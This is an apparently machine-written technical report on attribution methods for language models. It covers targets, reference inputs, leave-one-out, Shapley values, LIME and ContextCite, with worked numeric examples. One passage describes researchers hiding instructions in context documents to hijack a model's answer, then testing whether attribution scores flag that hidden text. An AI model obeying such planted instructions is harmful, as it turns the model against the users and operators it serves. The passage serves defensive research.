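# Attribution methods for neural language models

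## What it means to attribute a model's output

An attribution method divides a single prediction of a neural network among the things that produced it. It gives a score to each piece of the input or to each internal part of the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the scores as credit or blame for the prediction, which the method distributes among the input features. For a language model, the features are words or fragments of words, and the prediction is usually the next word.

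People want such scores because a model can reach right answers for the wrong reasons. In natural language inference, a standard test, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, recounts that models do decently on this test when they see only the second sentence. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this shortcut, but faithful scores would if they gave the first sentence almost no credit.

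A model's output can be attributed to more than the words in its input. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish attribution to input features, to internal components and to training data, and argue that all three rely on much the same techniques. The three still address different questions. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) use the example of a film review that a model has labelled positive or negative. They ask which tokens mattered most for the label and, separately, which training examples influenced it. This report covers attribution to inputs and components only, and takes the trained model as given.

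### From a prompt to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a sum of parts, which suits attribution well. As an example, we can trace the prompt "The film was not bad. Overall it was" through the network.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, which are often whole words or parts of words. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each position in the text. Every later layer reads this total and adds its result to it.

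Most layers contain two kinds of block. An attention block consists of several attention heads working side by side, and a head moves information from one position to another. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$, where $W_V$ is a matrix fixed in training. It then mixes the value vectors and adds the result to the stream at position $i$:

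$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ determines how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. For each $i$, the weights over all $j$ add up to 1. The head computes them for every prompt by comparing the vectors at the two positions. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can take information only from itself and earlier positions. For example, a head at "bad" might put most of its weight on "not" and so bring information about the negation to "bad".

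The other kind of block is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which handles each position separately. It turns its input vector into a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and converts the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are called neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states that attention mainly moves information between positions, while researchers often treat the MLP blocks as the place where more abstract processing happens.

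After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 3.0 for "good", 2.0 for "fine" and 1.5 for "poor", their probabilities would be about 63%, 23% and 14%. The model picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs again.

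Because every block adds to the same stream, the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks. The logit for "good" is therefore also a sum, with one term for each component. (Elhage and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes the sum more complicated but keeps it a sum.) These terms alone don't show how much each component contributed, because components also feed one another. A head that carries "not" to the position of "bad" may add almost nothing directly to the logit for "good", yet a later MLP block may be unable to raise that logit without the head's output.

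Many attribution methods also need the gradient. For a function of several numbers, the partial derivative with respect to one of them is the rate at which the output changes as that number changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives. For $g = uv$ at $u = 2$ and $v = 5$, the gradient is (5, 2), so raising $u$ by 0.01 raises $g$ by 0.05. Words can't be changed by small amounts like this, so for language models the gradient is taken with respect to the numbers in the embeddings. The gradient is attractive because it takes little computation. As Zhang and colleagues note, one or a few passes forward and backward through the network give the derivatives for every input at once, whereas altering $d$ features one at a time takes at least $d$ runs.

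### Three things a score may mean

An attribution is a set of scores that assigns a single number, or a change in it, to input tokens or internal components. This number, called the target, may be one logit or the difference between two. The definition allows different interpretations of a score, and three are common: sensitivity to a small change, share of the output, and effect of an intervention.

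A linear target shows how they differ. Let $f = 2u + 0.5v$, with $u = 1$ and $v = 10$, so that $f = 7$.

If the scores are sensitivities, they are the derivatives, 2 for $u$ and 0.5 for $v$, and $u$ looks four times as important. If they are shares of the output, they are the terms of the sum, 2 for $u$ and 5 for $v$, and $v$ accounts for more than two thirds of the output. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) draws the same contrast for a linear classifier. Sensitivity analysis returns the size of each weight, or its square, regardless of how strongly the input is present, while a decomposition multiplies the weight by the input.

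Researchers measure the effect of an intervention by changing an input, running the model again and recording the difference in output. Setting $v$ to 0 lowers $f$ by 5, which happens to equal $v$'s share. Setting $v$ to 8, perhaps because 8 is its average, lowers $f$ by only 1. The effect always depends on the replacement value. Researchers can also intervene inside the network. In activation patching, they overwrite a head's output with the value it had on another prompt.

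Sensitivity is the easiest of these to misread. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that sensitivity scores describe how a function's output changes, not the output's value. For example, an input of zero with a large weight has high sensitivity but contributes nothing to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls scores "local" if they describe the effect of infinitesimal changes around the input, and "global" if they describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline, an alternative input chosen for comparison. For a linear function, all the global methods it analyses give the same scores as multiplying the gradient by the input. They can give different scores for transformers because transformers are highly non-linear.

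*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that scores cannot, in general, be both sensitivities and shares of the output for piecewise-linear functions, which are made of straight stretches joined at bends. A function with a single input shows why. The slope is constant along a straight stretch, so a score that reflects the slope is constant too. But the output changes along that stretch, so a constant score cannot keep adding up to it.

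*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) classifies plain gradients as measures of local sensitivity, and layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP as decompositions. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network in portions. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings.

Sarpong and Commey separate attribution from causal analysis, which concerns what would happen if someone changed a feature from outside. Most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, compute associations relative to a chosen reference. They become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state about how the data arose. Intervening on a model's input is easily confused with intervening on the world. Deleting a word from a prompt and rerunning the model shows the word's effect on the model's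 computation, but not what the word does in the world, for instance whether a reviewer who wrote it disliked the film.

Attribution has many meanings, so it is unsurprising that methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this disagreement is probably not error, because sensitivities and shares need not rank words in the same order. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a table of scores means little unless its author states them.

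### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution scores can look right and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no reader would learn anything from it. If readers were instead asked which words decided their own judgement of a text, and their answers were presented as an explanation of the model, they would find it entirely plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

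Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge.

Human approval cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that usefulness cannot test it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, even though the highlights reflect nothing the model did.

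An implausible explanation is just as hard to judge by eye. Suppose the scores for a sentiment classifier favour "the" and "a" over "awesome" and "great". Either the classifier relies on function words, perhaps because of an accident in its training data, or the scores are wrong. Lyu and colleagues point out that the scores alone cannot show which is true. Finding relevant information inside the model is not enough either, since language models encode features such as tense and number even when a task does not use them. To find out, one has to change the words and observe the output. Attribution scores are therefore faithful to the extent that they match what the model does when someone changes the scored parts.

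An explanation never matches the model perfectly, because it simplifies and so loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or set of inputs. They also point out that every heat map that colours words by importance relies on the assumption that the words contribute independently of one another. They do not endorse this assumption, which can fail even for two ordinary words.

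### Dividing the credit for "not bad"

Consider an invented sentiment score that depends only on whether a review contains "not" and "bad":

$$f = -0.5n - 2b + 4nb$$

Here $n$ is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is defined the same way for "bad". Positive values mean a favourable review. The function has four possible values.

| Words present | $n$ | $b$ | Score $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
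| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "bad" | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 1 | +1.5 |

With neither word, the review's score is 0. Either word alone lowers the score, but together they raise it to 1.5, which is mildly positive. All of the 1.5 therefore comes from these two words, and the question is how much of it to attribute to each.

The formula gives −0.5 for "not" and −2 for "bad", but it does not assign the 4 from the product term to either word. Adding the words one at a time does not help much, because the result depends on the order. "Bad" lowers the score by 2 when it is added first and raises it by 2 when "not" is already there. Even though the function has only two inputs and every value is known exactly, the formula does not determine whether the 4 should go to "not", to "bad", to both in some proportion, or to the pair as a separate item.

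*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) examines how much each word of a machine translation depends on the source sentence and how much on the part of the translation already written. The balance matters because when a system produces fluent text that does not translate the source, researchers usually attribute the error to too much influence from the part already written.

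Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) argued that knowing which words mattered does not explain why they mattered, so in *Explaining Explanations* they studied how pairs of features act together. Their method, Integrated Hessians, scores each pair of features, and they tried it on sentences including "this movie was not bad".

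## Choosing the output, the units and the comparison

Before running any attribution method, a researcher has to decide which number to explain, which pieces of text to score, and what to compare the real input with. For the same model and prompt, a word that gets the top score under one set of decisions can get zero under another.

### Which number to explain

Write $z_t$ for the logit of a candidate token $t$ and $p_t$ for its softmax probability. The log-probability is the logarithm of $p_t$:

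$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\log p_t - \log p_f = z_t - z_f$$

A logit difference therefore depends only on how likely the two candidates are relative to each other.

In the earlier three-token example, the logits are 3.0 for "good", 2.0 for "fine" and 1.5 for "poor". Suppose removing a word from the prompt lowers the logits of "good" and "fine" by 1 each and leaves "poor" unchanged. The word's score is the target's value with the word minus its value without it.

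| Target | With the word | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit of "good" | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| probability of "good" | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| log-probability of "good" | −0.46 | −0.68 | 0.22 |
| logit of "good" minus logit of "fine" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| logit of "good" minus logit of "poor" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The word scores 1 for either of the two logits and 0 for their difference. It raises "good" and "fine" relative to "poor" but doesn't affect the choice between "good" and "fine". A single logit can be even more misleading. If removing the word lowered all three logits by 1, the word would score 1 for each of them, but no probability would change.

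Probabilities have a different weakness because they flatten out near 0 and 1. The derivative of $p_t$ with respect to $z_t$ is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. A word that strongly supports a confident prediction can therefore get a tiny score.

### Why this token rather than that one

Predicting the next token involves several choices at once, such as part of speech, tense and meaning, and scores for a single logit mix the evidence for all of them. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) proposed asking why a model predicted one token instead of a particular alternative, called the foil. In the paper's example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient × input, a method that multiplies each token's gradient by its embedding, usually gives the top score to the token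 just before the prediction, here "from". That token explains the "-ing" ending, but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking", which have the same ending. The token "dog" becomes important when the foil is "crying", and "stop" becomes important when the foil is "walking".

Adapting a method takes little work. Let $q(y|x)$ be the model's output for token $y$ on input $x$, and let $x_{\neg i}$ be the input with the embedding of token $i$ set to zero. The contrastive removal score is the ordinary score for the predicted token $t$ minus the ordinary score for the foil $f$:

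$$S_i = \big[q(t|x) - q(t|x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(f|x) - q(f|x_{\neg i})\big]$$

For gradient methods, Yin and Neubig take the gradient of $q(t|x) - q(f|x)$ in place of the gradient of $q(t|x)$.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word that rules out "herself" is "teenagers". They wrote rules to mark such words for five grammatical phenomena, and checked how high each method ranked them for GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. One measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the marked word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For pronouns that must agree in number, as in the "teenagers" sentence, the contrastive version raised it on GPT-2 from 0.50 to 0.86 for gradient × input and from 0.73 to 0.95 for removal. Random scores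 reached 0.74, so neither method beat chance without the contrast.

Contrast improved scores on average but not in every case. When the model had to choose "mouse" over "mice" after "this", adding contrast lowered the score of gradient × input on GPT-2 from 0.98 to 0.51. Ordinary gradient × input tends to rank the word immediately before the prediction highest, and here that is the deciding word, so the 0.98 may reflect position more than grammar. In most cases, the gain from contrast grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. The test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to, so it measures plausibility at least as much as faithfulness.

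Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, over 4,000 trials.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| none | 61.4% | – |
| gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| removal | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| contrastive removal | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Contrast raised the students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, a small gain at the edge of statistical significance. Their opinion of the removal scores improved far more than their guesses did. When GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, none of the explanations brought accuracy above 52.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

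The choice of foil can also change which part of the input looks important. Yin and Neubig had a model translate "You cannot bring your dog here" into French, and it chose the polite "votre" for "your". Scores computed without a foil highlighted only English words. With the familiar "ton" as the foil, the French words "Vous" and "pouvez", which the model had already written, also received high scores. Estimates of how much a translation depends on its source therefore vary with the target being explained.

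### Which pieces of text to score

A token that is only a fragment of a word often means nothing to a reader. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) shows scores for a review that calls a film "junk food cinema at its greasiest", where "greasiest" is split into "gr", "ea" and "siest". "gr" is among the most important tokens under one method and "ea" is under another, but a reader would want one score for the whole word.

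If the scores are shares of a total, the fragments' scores add up to the word's share, and the words' scores add up to the sentence's. The effects of removal don't add up this way. In the invented "not bad" function, the full review scores 1.5. Removing "not" lowers the score to −2, an effect of 3.5, and removing "bad" lowers it to −0.5, an effect of 2. These effects add up to 5.5, but removing both words lowers the score only to 0, an effect of 1.5. To score a phrase or sentence by removal, one has to remove all of it at once.

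Gradient methods give a number for every entry of a token's embedding, so the user has to combine these numbers into one score for the token. The usual options are to add them up or to take a norm, which measures their overall size. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose an embedding has only two entries, which contribute +3 and −3 to the target. The sum is 0 and the L1 norm is 6. If the contributions are −2 and −1 instead, the sum is −3 and the L1 norm is 3.

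Summing the contributions within a token keeps their sign, so the score can separate words that support a prediction from words that oppose it. The sum also preserves completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference in the target between the real and the reference input. But large contributions within a token can cancel and make it look irrelevant. A norm avoids this cancellation but loses the sign and the total. Yin and Neubig left gradient norms out of their user study partly because norms give no direction. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) uses the sum for each word. Enguehard also sums, then divides the results by their overall norm, which keeps the sign but makes the size of scores hard to compare across sentences.

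In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) measured how much this step matters, using classifiers whose deciding words they knew. They added examples to three datasets of film reviews and online comments, with invented tokens that determined each added example's label. The label depended on one token, on whether a second token was also present, or on the order of two tokens. Classifiers trained on this data got almost every added example right, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on those examples. The invented tokens must therefore have determined the predictions of the classifiers trained on them, so a good attribution method should rank these tokens first.

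On BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, ranking tokens by the L2 norm of the gradient put at least 99% of the planted tokens at the top in seven of nine tests. Averaging the entries of the same gradients found only 34% to 46%. The average describes the effect of raising every entry by the same small amount, which has no obvious meaning in an embedding. The norm did worse on an LSTM, an older kind of network, finding only about half of the planted tokens in most tests. The norm also discards sign, but these tests don't penalise that because the aim is only to find the tokens.

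The same experiments compared logits with probabilities, and the choice made little difference for plain gradients and gradient × input. In a classifier with two labels, switching to probabilities multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, $p(1-p)$, so the ranking cannot change much. The choice mattered for Integrated Gradients because it adds up gradients at many points between the reference and the real input, and this factor varies from point to point. In the online comments test with a single planted token, Integrated Gradients with a mask-token reference found 69% of the planted tokens using logits and about 28% using probabilities.

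### What to compare the input with

The choice of reference input determines what an attribution explains. In the "not bad" function, the output for the full review is 1.5 higher than for an empty one, and this difference is divided between the two words. The output is 3.5 higher than for a review that contains only "bad". All of that difference is due to "not", and "bad" scores 0 because it appears in both reviews. The first comparison explains why the review is favourable rather than neutral, and the second explains why it is favourable rather than damning.

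*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, recommends a reference that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. For text, it suggests setting every embedding to zero, on the grounds that unimportant words tend to end up with small embeddings. But in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), Integrated Gradients with a zero reference showed no discernible pattern, and the authors suspected that zero is unsuitable for word embeddings.

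A baseline with an output near zero is useful because the scores then add up to approximately the model's output. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, used this criterion for a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. They kept the markers at the start and end of each text and replaced the other tokens with zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens or the average embedding. Zero is a natural starting point for such a rating, but it has no special meaning for a next-token logit, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged. For a logit difference, zero means that the two candidates are equally likely.

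A reference that looks empty may still push the model's output in one direction. Padding tokens bring the texts in a batch to equal length, and mask tokens stand for hidden words that BERT and similar models learn to guess. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that a model's output at a length of 100 tokens was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. At a length of one token, both gave about 1.4, so even the mask is not neutral in very short texts. Enguehard argues that because the padding embedding is untrained, it could happen to lie close to a word with a definite meaning.

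In Enguehard's experiments, which of two attribution methods did better depended on the reference. The experiments compared Integrated Gradients with a variant, Discretized Integrated Gradients, whose path from the reference to the input runs through the embeddings of real words. They used three models and three sets of film reviews, and one measure was how far the prediction moved when Enguehard masked the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. On this measure, the variant did better in all nine combinations when the reference was padding, but Integrated Gradients did better in all nine when it was the mask token. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the review set SST-2, changing the reference from padding to the mask token raised the result for Integrated Gradients from 0.251 to 0.445 and for the variant from 0.310 to 0.384. The advantage that the variant's designers had reported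 seems to have depended on their reference.

Most models that generate text from left to right, including GPT-2, have no mask token. Enguehard recommends padding for GPT-2, but it has no padding token either, so people often use its end-of-text token. That token separates unrelated documents in training, so putting it in the middle of a sentence may signal a new document rather than a missing word.

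Another option is to replace a token with other tokens that could plausibly stand there. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by its probability given the rest of the prompt. If $r$ is the response and $p$ the prompt, the score of the token at position $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with position } i \text{ unknown})}$$

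Replacing a word keeps the prompt the same length, and the target is the probability of the whole response rather than of one token. If the rest of the prompt makes a word almost certain, the word scores near zero because its likely replacement is the same word. This happens even if deleting the word would make the response much less likely, so a low score means that the word adds little information, not that the model ignores it.

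Researchers can also write the reference by hand, changing the prompt as little as possible. For "The film was not bad", the reference could be "The film was very bad". Both are ordinary English, and the comparison isolates the change from "very" to "not". Researchers also use pairs like this to study a model's internal components. But the comparison explains only the difference between the two prompts, and someone has to choose that difference in advance.

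### Inputs the model never met in training

Deleting words can leave fragments such as "The was not", and replacing them can produce long rows of mask tokens. Few models are trained on text like this. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object that people expect scores to reflect what a model learned from data, but its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on chance factors such as its random initial weights. They reject an earlier objection, that when a model's accuracy drops, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strange input caused it. They argue that for a single trained model there is no such ambiguity, because replacing the words changed the prediction.

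They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A word's score is the model's output for that word minus its output for the mask token, which never appeared in this training. Suppose two such models both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one happens to give the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9, "good" scores 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "good".

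To see which replacements are least disruptive, Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy. They tested BERT and the related model RoBERTa on two datasets, training ten copies with different random seeds in each case. Mask tokens and blocking attention to the removed positions did best. Accuracy was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens, and up to 4.7 points lower when tokens were cut out of the text than when attention was blocked. Averaging over replacements drawn from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange an input is, because a fluent replacement can reverse the meaning of a review, for instance by changing "bad" to "good", and the model may then be right to change its prediction.

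Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of each training example with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens, so the model learns from the kind of input that the explanation will later use. Across six datasets, this lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on the reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods. Hase and colleagues do not claim that it completely removes the influence of the random seed. Because the training produces a different model, it can't fix the explanations of a model already in use.

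Some language models process masked text throughout training. Steerling-8B, presented in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), learns by reconstructing tokens hidden behind masks. Masking one of its input tokens is therefore a more natural test than it would be in GPT-2, which was not trained with masks. However, masking still removes context, and the scores still depend on the chosen target.

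### What to state with the scores

Anyone who publishes attribution scores should state:

- the exact target, including the token and position it refers to, any foil, and whether it is a logit, a probability or a log-probability;
- the unit scored, and whether the score for a word or phrase comes from adding its tokens' scores or from changing them all together;
- how the numbers for each embedding became one score, and whether that score keeps its sign and original scale;
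- the reference input in full, including any tokens left unchanged, and the target's value on both the reference and the real input;
- whether the model met inputs like the reference during training, and how far the scores change under another reasonable reference.

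## Scoring tokens by removal and by gradients

Once a researcher has chosen a target, a unit and a reference input, two families of methods can produce the scores. Removal methods change the text, run the model again and compare the outputs. Gradient methods keep the text fixed and use the derivatives of the target with respect to the embeddings. We can apply both by hand to the invented "not bad" function, $f = -0.5n - 2b + 4nb$.

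### Removing one token at a time

Leave-one-out, the simplest removal method, removes each token in turn while keeping all the others, and scores the token by how far the target falls. On the "not bad" review, it gives the removal effects found earlier, 3.5 for "not" and 2.0 for "bad", which add up to 5.5 rather than 1.5.

The excess comes from the product term. The 4 disappears whichever word goes, so leave-one-out counts it once for "not" and again for "bad".

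A token's score is positive if removing it lowers the target and negative if removing it raises the target. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) used both signs when removing words, phrases, single embedding entries and hidden units. Removals that made a decision worse showed which parts it had depended on, and removals that improved it showed which parts the model had used but should have ignored.

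When either of two words is enough to raise the score, leave-one-out makes the opposite mistake and undercounts their effect. In a second invented score, $g = \min(1, u + v)$, $u$ is 1 if a review contains "superb" and $v$ is 1 if it contains "wonderful". With both words, $g$ is 1. Removing either word leaves it at 1, so both words score zero, but removing both drops $g$ to 0. A leave-one-out score of zero therefore means that removing the token alone doesn't change the model's output, but the model may still have used the token.

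### Averaging over the order of the words

Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, correct both mistakes. The calculation starts from the reference input and adds the tokens one at a time. A token's score in one order is the change in the target when it is added, and its final score is the average over all possible orders.

| Order | "not" | "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.5 | +2.0 | 1.5 |
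| "bad", then "not" | +3.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| average | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

For $n$ tokens, let $v(S)$ be the target when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The score of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$. The changes along any one order add up to the difference between the reference and the real input, so the averages do too. In the "superb" and "wonderful" example, whichever word comes first gets the full 1, and averaging over the orders gives each word 0.5.

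The zero for "bad" is the average of −2 and +2, so it doesn't mean that the word had no effect.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and proved that, among methods whose scores add up in this way, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. The proof takes $v(S)$ as given, but defining $v(S)$ requires deciding what it means for a word to be absent. Sarpong and Commey describe two common choices, which are to fill the gaps from a reference regardless of the remaining words, or to average over the values that tend to occur alongside those words. The two agree only when features are independent, which words in a sentence are not, so two people can report different Shapley values for the same prompt.

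Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the tokens, which takes $2^n$ runs, or about a million for a prompt of 20 tokens. In practice, people average over a random sample of orders, and each order takes about $n$ runs. In the "not bad" example, a single order misses each word's true value by 2, and with 100 random orders the typical error falls to about 0.2. The scores from every order add up to exactly 1.5, so a correct total doesn't show that the sample was large enough. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also warns that many of the partial inputs may look nothing like the model's training data.

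### Fitting a linear model to random removals

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, a method for any classifier that replaces the model with a much simpler one that behaves similarly near a single input. For text, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each shortened text, and fits a linear function that predicts the model's output from which words remain. The function's coefficients are the words' scores. Texts closer to the original get more weight in the fit, and the user chooses how much more.

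That choice can change the scores a great deal. Fitting all four versions of the "not bad" review gives:

| Weight with 0, 1 and 2 words removed | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 2.17 | 0.67 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Equal weights reproduce the Shapley values here, though they usually don't in longer texts. With equal weights, the fitted function is $-1 + 1.5n$, which misses each of the four true values by 1 because a linear function cannot represent the product term. Ignoring the empty review reproduces the leave-one-out scores instead.

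Lundberg and Lee found the weighting that makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values for any number of features, and called the method Kernel SHAP. A text that keeps $k$ of $d$ features gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

With five words, the weight is 0.2 for texts that keep one word or four, and 0.067 for texts that keep two or three. For the empty and the full text, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fitted function has to match the model exactly on both texts, which gives the method its completeness.

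Because LIME deletes tokens at random, two runs on the same input can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows several sources of uncertainty in LIME and warns users not to overlook them.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the approach to the documents that people give a language model along with a question. They usually score whole sentences, in four steps:

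1. The model answers the question with the full context.
2. The method draws random versions of the context, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
3. For each version $k$, it computes the probability $p_k$ that the model assigns to its original answer, and converts it to $y_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear fit better.
4. It fits a linear function with the LASSO, a form of regression that charges for every coefficient that isn't zero.

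If $v_{ki}$ is 1 when version $k$ contains sentence $i$ and 0 otherwise, the LASSO chooses the constant $c$ and the scores $w_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_k \Big(y_k - c - \sum_i w_i v_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term pushes most scores to exactly zero, which is suitable because few sentences tend to matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two, and found only a small number even in long contexts. When $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $k \log d$, far more slowly than the length of the document.

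In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed 32 runs of the model, while leave-one-out would have needed 99. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear function fitted well. The saving is larger for longer documents. Wikipedia articles in the TyDi QA question set average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872. Scores improved with 64, 128 or 256 runs, but 32 were enough to match or beat leave-one-out and several methods that take less computation. The runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the answer.

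Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer, then checked whether the hidden text got the top score. On Llama-3-8B, it did in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, the rate was 90% for 20 handwritten attacks and 85% for 22 attacks optimised by an algorithm. In some of the misses, the attack had changed the answer only slightly.

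The linear fit was less accurate when they scored single words instead of sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. Sentences aren't fully independent either. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John.

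They also expect problems when many sentences carry the same information, because the answer changes only if all of them are removed. Suppose five sentences state the same fact and the output is 1 as long as any of them remains. A random version drops all five with probability 1/32, so 32 runs include about one such version on average. Even with unlimited runs and no penalty, the fit would give each sentence a score of 1/16, while its Shapley value is 1/5. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to hold back a few random versions and compare the fitted function's predictions with the model's actual outputs on them. A sentence that supports the answer can also score near zero because the model had already learned the fact in training.

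### Replacing words with plausible ones

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, avoid gaps in the text by having RoBERTa suggest replacements. Their method starts with random scores. At each step it picks 30% of the tokens at random, replaces them with RoBERTa's suggestions, and measures the drop $\Delta p$ in the probability of the token under study. It then adds

$$\log \frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$$

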